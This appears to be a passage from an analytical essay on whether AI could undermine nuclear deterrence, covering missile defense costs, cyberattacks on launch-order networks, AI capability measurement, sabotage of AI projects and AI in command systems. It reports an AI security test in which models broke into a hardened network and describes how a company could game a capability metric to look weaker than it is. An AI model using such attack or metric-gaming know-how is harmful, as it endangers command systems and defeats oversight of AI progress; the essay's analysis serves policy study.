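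A defense that would fail against a full arsenal could still stop the few warheads that survive a first strike. If five survived, a defense with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one would stop all five about 95 percent of the time. The American Physical Society points out that the United States plans to have far more land- and sea-based interceptors than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. This gives China a reason to build more missiles, and its hundreds of new silos may be partly a response.

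### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defense, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from any country. Its most ambitious part is a large group of orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles during the boost phase. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces this idea to a 1961 Air Force program and describes the present plan as more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a design from the Reagan administration's missile defense program.

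The program has since become more modest. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said it was giving priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and the second, due in 2035, will depend on new technology such as directed energy. By August, 12 contractors had passed ground tests for the space interceptors. Flight tests don't begin until 2027, so none of these interceptors has yet hit a target in space.

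Protecting leaders from a surprise attack could make deterrence more stable, because it helps a government survive long enough to order retaliation. Missile defense for cities has the opposite effect, because it weakens the other side's threat to retaliate. A rival may not be able to tell which defense the United States is building, because the same sensors and many of the same interceptors could serve both.

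Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system that did everything in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon says outsiders misunderstand its design, but it has refused to brief the budget office. According to Defense One (2026), the estimate falls to $448 billion without the space interceptors, and Guetlein has said he will not produce them unless they are affordable. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to pass the next $18 billion for the program. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that Guetlein had warned the program would probably end without more funding.

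Space interceptors cost so much because they circle the Earth in low orbits and can't stay above one place, so nearly all of them are out of range at any moment. The American Physical Society calculated how many the United States would need to have one in range of each missile if North Korea launched several at about the same time.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit, if they fire at once | If officers have 30 seconds to decide |
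|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fueled | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fueled | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fueled | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fueled | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fueled missiles are harder to intercept because they burn out in about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for liquid-fueled ones. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who helped lead the physicists' study, estimate in *Golden Dome* (2025) that protecting the whole continental United States from ten solid-fueled missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors. They consider a comprehensive shield almost certainly infeasible.

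The budget office chose a constellation of 7,800 space-based interceptors, which could take two shots at each of ten missiles. It concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm such a system with the missiles they already have, according to passages quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

### What AI could change

Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI might improve missile defense by predicting a missile's path sooner, combining data from many sensors to pick out the warhead, and helping design lighter interceptors. Faster decisions alone would be valuable in the boost phase. In the table, removing the 30 seconds allowed for a decision cuts the number of interceptors needed against solid-fueled missiles by more than half.

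But those 30 seconds also protect against mistakes. Interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often have to fly over China, and any that missed would come down there or in Russia. Firing them by mistake, for example at a harmless rocket, could start a crisis with a country that had done nothing. A faster system would therefore also have to be much more reliable, and Sagan's history of false alarms gives little reason to assume it would be.

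AI would also have trouble learning to recognize decoys. It needs examples, and the best ones come from the rival's own missile tests. Winter-Levy pointed out that a rival who knows others are watching can stage misleading tests to corrupt the data. And if a balloon with a warhead inside looks the same to a sensor as an empty one, no analysis of that sensor's data can tell them apart. A superhuman AI might design a better sensor, but the defender would still have to build it and put it in the right place.

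Software can't change the interceptors' orbits either. If 20 of the 7,800 interceptors must be in range at any moment, the defender has to buy 390 for each one it can use. Air resistance drags them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000. The budget office's estimate already assumes very cheap launches, which make up less than 5 percent of the cost, so even cheaper rockets would save little. SpaceX's roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites suggest that a company could build enough interceptors, but the greater obstacle is their price, about $22 million each.

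Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of space interceptors to catch whatever a first strike missed. By Lamb and Grego's estimate, they could handle only about ten solid-fueled missiles fired together. The whole space layer would cost $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each of those ten missiles. If AI cut the cost a hundredfold, far more than the tenfold cut Pimpale expects for military hardware, it would still be over $700 million per missile, several times the price of a long-range missile. The interceptors could engage more missiles in the midcourse phase, when there is more time to reach a target, but then they would face the decoys.

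The attacker could intercept the surviving missiles more easily if they were launched one at a time. Other interceptors move into range within about 200 seconds, so the same constellation could deal with a second missile launched a few minutes after the first. Crews that had lost contact with their headquarters might well fire at scattered times. An attack on the victim's command network could therefore help missile defense even if it only prevented a coordinated launch.

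### Ways around a shield

A state that doubts its missiles will get through can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to an enemy coast, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Other possibilities include gliding warheads that maneuver, short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, and nuclear weapons hidden in the enemy's country beforehand. Golden Dome is meant to stop cruise missiles and gliding warheads too, but interceptors in orbit cannot stop a torpedo.

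At 100 km per hour, a torpedo would take two and a half days to cross 6,000 km of ocean. That is too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, but for retaliation, a slow weapon that is sure to arrive meets Waltz's condition as well as a fast one does. The torpedo would still have to survive the first strike, it could directly threaten only places near the water, and coastal defenders would have days to search for it. A weapon hidden abroad would be worse for everyone, since its owner could easily lose control of it and its discovery could start a war.

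Even missiles can avoid a shield if they are launched from outside its range. The physicists' constellation goes no farther north than 45 degrees, which is enough to cover North Korea, and its interceptors can reach about 1,000 km, or nine degrees of latitude, beyond that. A Russian submarine in the Barents Sea, at 70 degrees or more, would be out of range. Covering it would require orbits that go farther north. Those orbits would spread the interceptors over more of the Earth, so the constellation would have to be larger.

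### Stopping the launch order

An attacker might avoid having to find hundreds of hidden weapons by blocking launch orders. But unlike destroying the weapons, this works only until the victim repairs the network or finds another way to send the order.

How long an attacker must interrupt communications depends on the weapon. To stop a government from launching its silo missiles on warning, the attacker must block launch orders only until its own warheads land, which takes half an hour or less. To keep orders from reaching a submarine that can stay at sea for months, it must block every message until it finds and sinks the submarine or the victim surrenders. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a cyberattack would mainly give other parts of a first strike time to work. It would do the most harm to states that rely on launching quickly, a practice Waltz warned against.

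Nuclear states send orders by several routes, which use different frequencies and software. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Airborne command posts are hard to track because the curve of the Earth hides an aircraft flying at 10 km from ground radars more than about 400 km away.

If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of blocking each of six independent routes, it would have only a 53 percent chance of blocking all six. This calculation fails if the routes share a hidden weakness, as the American warning links did in 1961, when they all ran through one relay station. AI that can examine huge amounts of code and technical records might be very good at finding such weaknesses.

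Old equipment offers some protection because a radio with no software cannot be hacked, though it can still be jammed or bombed. A state would lose some of this protection if it replaced old equipment with digital systems and kept no backup.

An attacker can't safely rehearse on the real network. It would also have to get in early and stay hidden for months, and a routine repair might lock it out without the attacker knowing. If the network's owner discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a first strike was coming. Even Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, though he expects AI to find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay one.

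### Letters of last resort

Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, in case the government is destroyed. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. An enemy that destroyed London and cut every link to the submarine could not stop him from opening the letter and following it, and the loss of contact would probably help convince him that the country had been destroyed.

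Only the prime minister is supposed to know the orders in the letter, which may be not to fire. For Waltz, this uncertainty would be enough to deter an attack, since an attacker can't risk its cities on a guess about what the letter says. But the arrangement depends on the judgment of the commander, who must not mistake a loss of contact caused by a technical fault for the end of the country.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might also let people other than the president order a launch if AI-guided drones made it too easy to kill the president. This would make an attack on the leadership less useful, but it would also make unauthorized use harder to prevent. Automatic retaliation, such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, would go further.

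### What AI hackers have shown so far

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 test is the strongest recent evidence that AI can break into a well-protected network. The institute had hardened its simulated company network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in by doing original security research, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

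The test network differed from a nuclear command network in important ways. The models faced no active defenders and started with extra access, which is one of the hardest things to get on an isolated network. The test also left out separate radio links, old analog equipment and officers who could carry on without a computer. It is good evidence that AI could break into the ordinary digital systems around a nuclear force, such as those for maintenance and supplies, but weak evidence that AI could stop every launch order.

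AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. They have an advantage because they can give an AI system the full code, let it attack a copy of the network every day, and repair what it finds, while an attacker has to work from incomplete information. But finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it, especially in a command system, where a bad repair could block an order. A state far behind in AI might also miss flaws that its rival's systems can find. Its safest response would be to keep at least one simple way of sending orders that uses very little software.

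### Signs that the condition is failing

A missile defense that could block retaliation would be hard to hide, because other countries could count the satellites in orbit and watch the flight tests. The most important tests would use several missiles launched at an unannounced time, with decoys designed by a team that didn't work on the defense. By the rule of three, demonstrating a 99 percent success rate would take about 300 tests without a failure. Current midcourse tests cost $200 million to $300 million each, so 300 of them would cost $60 billion to $90 billion. At the past rate of 20 tests in 25 years, they would take 375 years.

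Cheaper targets and interceptors could make a large program of realistic tests possible, so a sharp rise in the number of these tests would be a warning sign. Another would be a fall in the cost of engaging one more missile, from tens of billions of dollars to less than the missile's price.

Weaknesses in a command network would be much harder for outsiders to see. A government could have its best AI attack a full-scale copy of its own network, with defenders on duty, and measure how long the AI kept every communication route blocked at once. A 30-minute interruption would endanger a force that relied on launching silo missiles on warning, while one lasting several weeks would begin to threaten submarines. The government would almost certainly keep the results secret. Outsiders might notice only its response, such as bringing back older radios or giving submarine commanders more authority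 to fire on their own.

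## Could governments still judge the danger, and would one strike early?

Outsiders can't see most of a country's strength in AI, just as they can't see a flaw in its command network. Waltz wanted leaders to be able to judge who is stronger and, above all, to foresee what a war would do to them. He could treat these judgments separately because a few surviving warheads would ruin a country whichever side had the larger arsenal. A large AI lead would again make the second judgment depend on the first. If AI can find submarines or block launch orders, a leader who doesn't know how good a rival's AI is can't know how many of his own warheads would reach their targets.

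### Counting missiles, measuring AI

Satellites can count missile silos, which take months to dig, but an AI model is a file that its owner can replace with a better one within weeks. On December 4, 2026, the American company Anthropic published charts of its progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a similar chart that also included an unreleased November model. Rival governments know about these models only because the companies chose to disclose them.

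Analysts who can't test a model often estimate its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. More compute has usually meant more ability, and large data centers are hard to hide. But Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post that accompanied Anthropic's charts, that outside estimates of the company's compute have often been too high. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect because better algorithms account for much of the recent progress.

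An intelligence analyst who overestimates the compute a frontier model needs may dismiss a small but dangerous project. If an AI chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, training with 10²⁶ operations over 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, which would draw about 45 megawatts. Training with 10²⁵ operations over the same period takes about 2,900 chips and 4 or 5 megawatts, less than many factories use.

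Other measurements can also mislead. Pretraining loss, which both companies charted, measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Faisal reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. Direct tests can understate a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing, so two governments could test the same model honestly and disagree about what it can do.

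Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI vary just as much. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could end up nine months behind. The three-month gap that Raschka calculated for early December was 64 days when the Chinese model came out on November 4, and it grew because another 29 days passed without a better Chinese model.

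An average can also hide the skills that matter most. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. American and British government testers then measured its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The second comparison is far more relevant to the risk of attacks on command networks. Neither comparison measures the ability to find submarines, and Chinese laboratories may have private models too.

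Waltz would probably answer that leaders never needed to know exactly who was ahead. That is still a good answer for the leading state, which knows what one surviving submarine could do to it. It reassures the lagging state much less, because that state has to guess whether any of its submarines would survive. Intelligence agencies could test their judgment by recording sealed estimates of what a rival's unreleased models can do and checking them when the models are released. If the estimates were usually right to within a month or two, AI strength would be easier to judge than it now appears.

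### Is the world still bipolar?

The United States and Russia still have the most warheads, but the United States and China lead in economic weight and AI. Neither pair includes every country that matters in a nuclear crisis. Russia has no AI company near the frontier but could destroy the United States, and China has a large economy, advanced AI and a growing arsenal that may already be able to survive an attack.

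With three nuclear powers, there is no number of warheads that satisfies everybody. Suppose two of them each want as many as the other two states combined. If their arsenals are *a* and *b* and the third is *c*, they need

a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c,

which is possible only if *c* is zero. The United States would now need 5,020 usable warheads to match Russia and China together, and Russia would then be far behind. Waltz would call the race pointless, and he would be right unless AI made disarming attacks feasible.

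A third power can also discourage a first strike. If the United States fired three warheads at each of 300 Chinese silos, it would use 900 of its roughly 1,770 deployed warheads and have only about half its force left to face Russia, which has about 1,800. But Waltz's claim that weaker states can't usefully pool their strength may not apply to AI. Allies could share software that tracks submarines in an afternoon, and doing so takes far less trust than sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons.

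The end of New START has made even counting warheads harder. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, during which inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. Satellite images can show a silo but not the number of warheads on the missile inside.

Waltz's theory doesn't cover private companies, which hold the leading AI systems. Their decisions can change how strong a country is, though they are not poles because they have no territory or nuclear forces. According to Faisal, in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks because it was worried about AI improving itself. Officials in Beijing would have to guess whether the company had acted alone or on orders from Washington, and whether the delay was real. Companies also keep their training figures from competitors, so a government may not know how its own country's laboratories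 compare.

The world is therefore closer to three nuclear poles and two AI poles than to the bipolar system Waltz described in 1964. In his later work, he thought nuclear deterrence could keep the peace without bipolarity, so this weakens his argument less than it might seem. The change would become serious if Washington began to plan for disarming or matching both rivals at once. Outsiders could probably tell from its published force plans and budgets.

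### When an AI promises success

Waltz thought doubt restrains an attacker. An attacker who could lose 100 times what he could gain needs to be about 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation. On this view, better AI changes little until a leader believes its assessment of the enemy's weapons, and Lalwani doubts that a president would.

But leaders can also trust a machine too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes "hype periods", early in the life of a technology, when people think it works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Later there may be "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. Horowitz worries about overconfidence in a system for identifying missile launches that had too little training data and might be open to hacking. An AI that plans a disarming strike might also be open to hacking, and it would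 have too little training data because nobody has data on such strikes.

Suppose the AI forecasts a 99.9 percent chance that a strike will succeed when the real chance is 95 percent. Success is worth 1 to the leader, and retaliation after a failed strike is worth −100. He expects to gain 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, but his true expected result is 0.95 − 5, or about −4. An error of about five percentage points, which would be excellent accuracy in most fields, makes a losing strike look worthwhile.

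A leader who reasons carefully would also ask how often the AI approves bad plans. Suppose he thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of working, and the AI approves 99 percent of the plans that would work and 5 percent of those that would fail. By Bayes' rule, its approval should make him about 95 percent confident that the attack would work. For him to be 99 percent confident, the AI would have to approve no more than about 1 percent of bad plans. If he initially gave the attack a 10 percent chance, which seems generous for an operation nobody has ever tried, reaching 99 percent would require an AI that approves no more than about 1 bad plan in 900.

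To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, a government needs roughly 300 tests without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 470 if one fails. It can't run even one full test of a disarming strike. A brilliant record in mathematics or programming can't replace such tests, because in those fields people can check a proof or run a program.

Generals have promised too much before, but General Sundarji couldn't explain to Rajiv Gandhi how India would protect its cities from retaliation. A superhuman AI would always have an explanation, which might be persuasive but wrong, and perhaps no adviser could find the mistake.

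In peacetime Waltz's reading still seems the better one, because a leader with doubts can choose to do nothing. In a crisis, doing nothing also looks dangerous. With the same stakes, a leader who sees a 10 percent chance that the other side will strike first needs to be only about 89 percent sure of success, and an overconfident forecast could easily make him that sure. Governments could study this in war games by giving officials forecasts from systems of known accuracy, with and without time pressure, and measuring how closely their trust matches each system's accuracy. They could also log an AI's predictions about ordinary military questions and check how often those it rates 99 percent likely come true.

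### What a threatened state might do

A state that fears for its deterrent can act long before anyone can disarm it. Pimpale expects that merely believing AI may weaken deterrence will lead major powers to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. More silos and submarines would help for a while, because the attacker would have to build enough to deal with them. Winter-Levy mentioned a less visible response in the 80,000 Hours interview. A navy might send its submarines fewer messages so that the enemy has less to intercept. Like letting lower-ranking officers order a launch, this protects the ability to retaliate but makes mistakes more likely.

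Launch on warning has the clearest drawback. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance each year of a disarming attack and thinks that being ready to launch on warning would halve it. Suppose also that a serious false alarm reaches the leader every five years, and that he would believe one in 20 of them. The policy then removes half a percentage point of annual risk but adds one point of risk from a mistaken launch, since 1/5 × 1/20 is 1 percent. If he would believe only one in 100, it adds 0.2 points and looks worthwhile. Whether the policy reduces the total risk therefore depends on how well officers handle false alarms, and Sagan found that American forces handled several badly. It also depends on whether the fear of attack is realistic. A government that misjudges its rival's AI may accept the extra danger without becoming any safer.

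Horowitz's main conclusion is similar. He argues that states that trust their ability to retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while insecure states may accept a faster but less reliable system. He is predicting from incentives because, as he admits, there is only early evidence of how militaries will use AI in this role. Evidence for his prediction would include warheads moving from storage onto missiles, new warning satellites, and exercises in which crews practice quick launches.

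The leading state might also strike early. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with far better AI could be tempted to attack before its rivals catch up, much as Admiral Radford wanted any nuclear war to come before the Soviet Union achieved "atomic plenty". Winter-Levy counters that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as the aggressor and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked attack. The example is reassuring, though the American arsenal was very small for much of that time and could not have guaranteed a quick victory.

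### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of early attack to keep the peace, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that races to build superintelligence can dominate the others if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

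The threats would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as having an insider or hacker spoil a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling. Bombing the data center would be close to the last step. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this is already the default among the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend explaining the escalation ladder to rivals, building data centers far from cities and letting inspectors in. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next without human help.

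Unlike the mutual assured destruction its name recalls, MAIM requires a government to act while a rival is still preparing, on its own judgment of how far the preparations have gone. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss. MAIM's threatened attack happens only if the threat fails to deter the rival, and it would then be what Waltz called preventive war, at least on the upper steps of the ladder.

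Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a government watching chips and data centers might miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI progress is gradual, so there is no single moment when a rival would know to act, and that sabotage might not stop it anyway. Winter-Levy questions how much a rival would fear losing the race. A leader who struck early would risk nuclear war. He says governments know what that looks like, while life after another country has won the AI race is far harder to picture and may not be as bad.

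In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics by arguing that deterrence has never required perfect information or perfectly clear red lines, and that states can improve both by talking. Large AI projects also employ many people, which gives spies plenty of openings. This is a fair reply to the charge that governments would see nothing, but a weaker one to the problem of timing. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so human involvement may shrink by a few percent at a time. A spy could then read every internal message and still not know when the line was crossed.

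The proposal would look stronger if rivals could agree privately on three or four observable events that would count as crossing the line. In a simulation, teams from each side could receive the same partial intelligence about a fictional project and decide separately whether it had crossed the line. If they often disagreed, the threat would be too vague to rely on.

### Bombing a data center

Waltz doubted preventive strikes on nuclear programs because the target can rebuild in greater secrecy, and because an attack becomes far too dangerous once the target might have even one usable bomb.

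His first reason applies only partly to AI. A large data center needs a lot of electricity and thousands of scarce chips, so it is easy to find and slow to replace. But a finished model is much easier to save than Iran's uranium was. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The owner can store copies in several countries and run the model on whatever chips survive, though with far fewer instances running at once. Pimpale accepts that sabotage works only early, because once the lead is large enough, the most useful systems already exist.

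Quieter sabotage has a mixed record too. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. An attacker that wanted to halt American AI would also have to reach several companies at once. If it had an independent 70 percent chance of crippling each of three projects, it would stop all three only about a third of the time.

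But a short delay may matter more in AI than in a nuclear program. If the leader is seven months ahead, spoiling three months of its work removes almost half the lead. Three months could also be valuable to a state that needs time to disperse its launchers or build decoys.

Waltz's other reason applies more strongly to AI. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them, but the United States and China have had them for decades. An attacker would therefore face the danger that Waltz thought would begin with the first bomb as soon as an American or Chinese AI project started. A missile that hit a data center in Virginia would be an attack on American territory. Nuclear deterrence would therefore protect the project, even if the attacker feared that the project might end deterrence.

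This protection is weakest against hacking and bribery. A threat of nuclear retaliation for hacking a training run would not be believable, and Atwell and Logan found that nuclear-armed rivals are more likely than others to engage in indirect conflict. Covert sabotage seems much more likely than bombing, though it could lead to a wider conflict if the victim mistook it for an attack on its command network.

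A rough calculation shows what a lagging state would have to believe before it struck. Suppose it counts nuclear war as a loss of 100 and falling under a rival's domination as a loss of 50. If it sees a 20 percent chance of domination, its expected loss from waiting is 10. A strike that halves that chance reduces the expected loss by 5, so it is worthwhile only if it brings less than a 5 percent chance of nuclear war. If the strike lowers the chance of domination only from 20 to 18 percent, the reduction is 1 and the limit falls to 1 percent. Bombing the homeland of a nuclear power surely carries more risk than that. But the same calculation would favor a raid if a leader thought domination was almost certain and that one raid could prevent it. Sagan would add that the officers briefing that leader might favor the raid in any case.

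Records of how governments debated whether to attack in the past, especially the Soviet debate over China in 1969 and the American one a few years earlier, could help show whether a government would strike early. If fear of a small retaliation held leaders back, data centers in nuclear states are probably safe from bombing. If leaders mainly doubted that a raid would work, better intelligence and weapons could remove that restraint.

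### What inspectors could check

Misjudging AI strength makes each of these dangers worse, so disclosure looks like the obvious remedy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the reports. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. A sudden rise in the share used to improve models would be a warning sign of a race. Kaplan favors having auditors work inside the companies and reporting several measurements, including a general score for finished models and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

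If governments judged models by a single number, companies could try to game it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text poorly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. Compute is harder to fake, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If strong models need as little compute as those figures suggest, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous ones. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models and that the strongest may have used more.

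These proposals are mostly about companies in one country. Rival states would need inspectors who could run agreed tests on a model without copying it, and they would have to trust that the host country had no better model. Under New START, inspectors checking a sample of missiles had a list of where all the missiles were, but nobody could offer a believable list of every copy of every AI model.

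Accurate information could also make matters worse. A nervous government could relax if inspectors confirmed that its rival's lead was three months and shrinking, but it would have reason to act soon if the lead turned out to be two years and growing. Disclosure helps most while the gap is small, so waiting for a large lead before negotiating would lose its main benefit.

Pimpale is too pessimistic in thinking that the leader would have no incentive to join a treaty because only the lagging state would gain. A frightened rival that launched on a false alarm would kill people in the leading state, so the leader would also gain from a treaty that reassured its rival. It might accept a limit on space interceptors or tracking satellites if the other state kept most of its land-based warheads in storage, as China did for decades. Inspectors can count satellites and visit warhead stores without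 either side having to reveal what its AI could do.

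## Would AI-run command systems make accidental or mistaken launch more likely?

A government that fears for its deterrent will want to detect an attack sooner and decide faster, and AI could help with both. But using AI this way threatens two of Waltz's conditions, that a state can wait out a false alarm and that it controls the use of its weapons. Sagan found that American officers often failed to meet these conditions. AI could take over work that those officers did badly, so it might reduce the risk of accidental or mistaken launch as well as add to it.

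AI could do three jobs in a nuclear command system. It could interpret warning data, for example by judging whether a bright spot in a satellite image is a missile. It could advise leaders by summarizing the situation, predicting the enemy's next move or suggesting targets. Or it could hold the authority to launch. An officer can catch a mistake in the first job and a president can catch one in the second, but a missile launched by mistake in the third can't be called back. The first two jobs are still dangerous because they shape what a president believes in the few minutes he has, so an AI's mistake could lead him to order a launch even when the final decision is his.

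### What governments have promised

Governments usually promise to keep a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the term to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon may engage only targets that a person has selected and authorized. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, which otherwise goes ahead. Seven of the nine nuclear states have made some promise of human control, and the association lists none from Israel or North Korea.

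| State | Statement | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Treaty report, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Treaty report, 2026 | Humans play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
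| China | Joint statement with the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Decisions on nuclear use |

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That rules out AI for the third job but not the other two. The American, British and French promises go further because they also cover "informing" a decision, which includes warning and advice. But they only require that people take part, so an officer who read a computer's conclusion aloud to the president would arguably satisfy them. Congress put a version into the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's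 decisions. That principle applies to how the military carries out an order and doesn't cover how the president decides to give it.

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that command systems that use AI will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. According to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on arms control, Russia and other nuclear states opposed the nonbinding resolution. But a few months later Russia made its own promise, the first of its kind known to the newsletter's author.

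The most recent promises are vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). On December 4 the countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear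 states had boycotted their conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

Outsiders can't verify any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* finds it unclear whether the United States and China have done anything to carry out their 2024 statement. Two practical steps might do more than another declaration. One is the channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026, along with faster work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The other is regular notice of missile tests. China reportedly gave the United States little warning before it test-fired a missile from a submarine on July 6, 2026, and a warning system might misread an unexpected launch.

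There is little evidence of how governments actually use AI in nuclear command. Some of it appears in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech to Nobel laureates by Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and helps it interpret "vast data streams". That could mean missile warning or something much more routine. No government has said that AI advises its leaders on nuclear use, and the only known system that came close to holding launch authority is a Soviet one from the Cold War.

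### What AI could do better

Horowitz argues that algorithms might make fewer mistakes than people who are tired, angry or badly trained. Faster detection could also give leaders more time. If AI cut the time officers need to assess a warning from five minutes to one, a president with ten minutes to decide would have fourteen. This makes a mistake less likely only if the president gets the extra minutes, and a government could instead use them to launch sooner.

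Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would be careless with such systems. Officers want weapons that work and stay under their control, and the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its use in the American military. This argument has the same weakness as Waltz's, because the Strategic Air Command also wanted to control its weapons in 1962, when its airmen at Malmstrom bypassed the launch safeguards.

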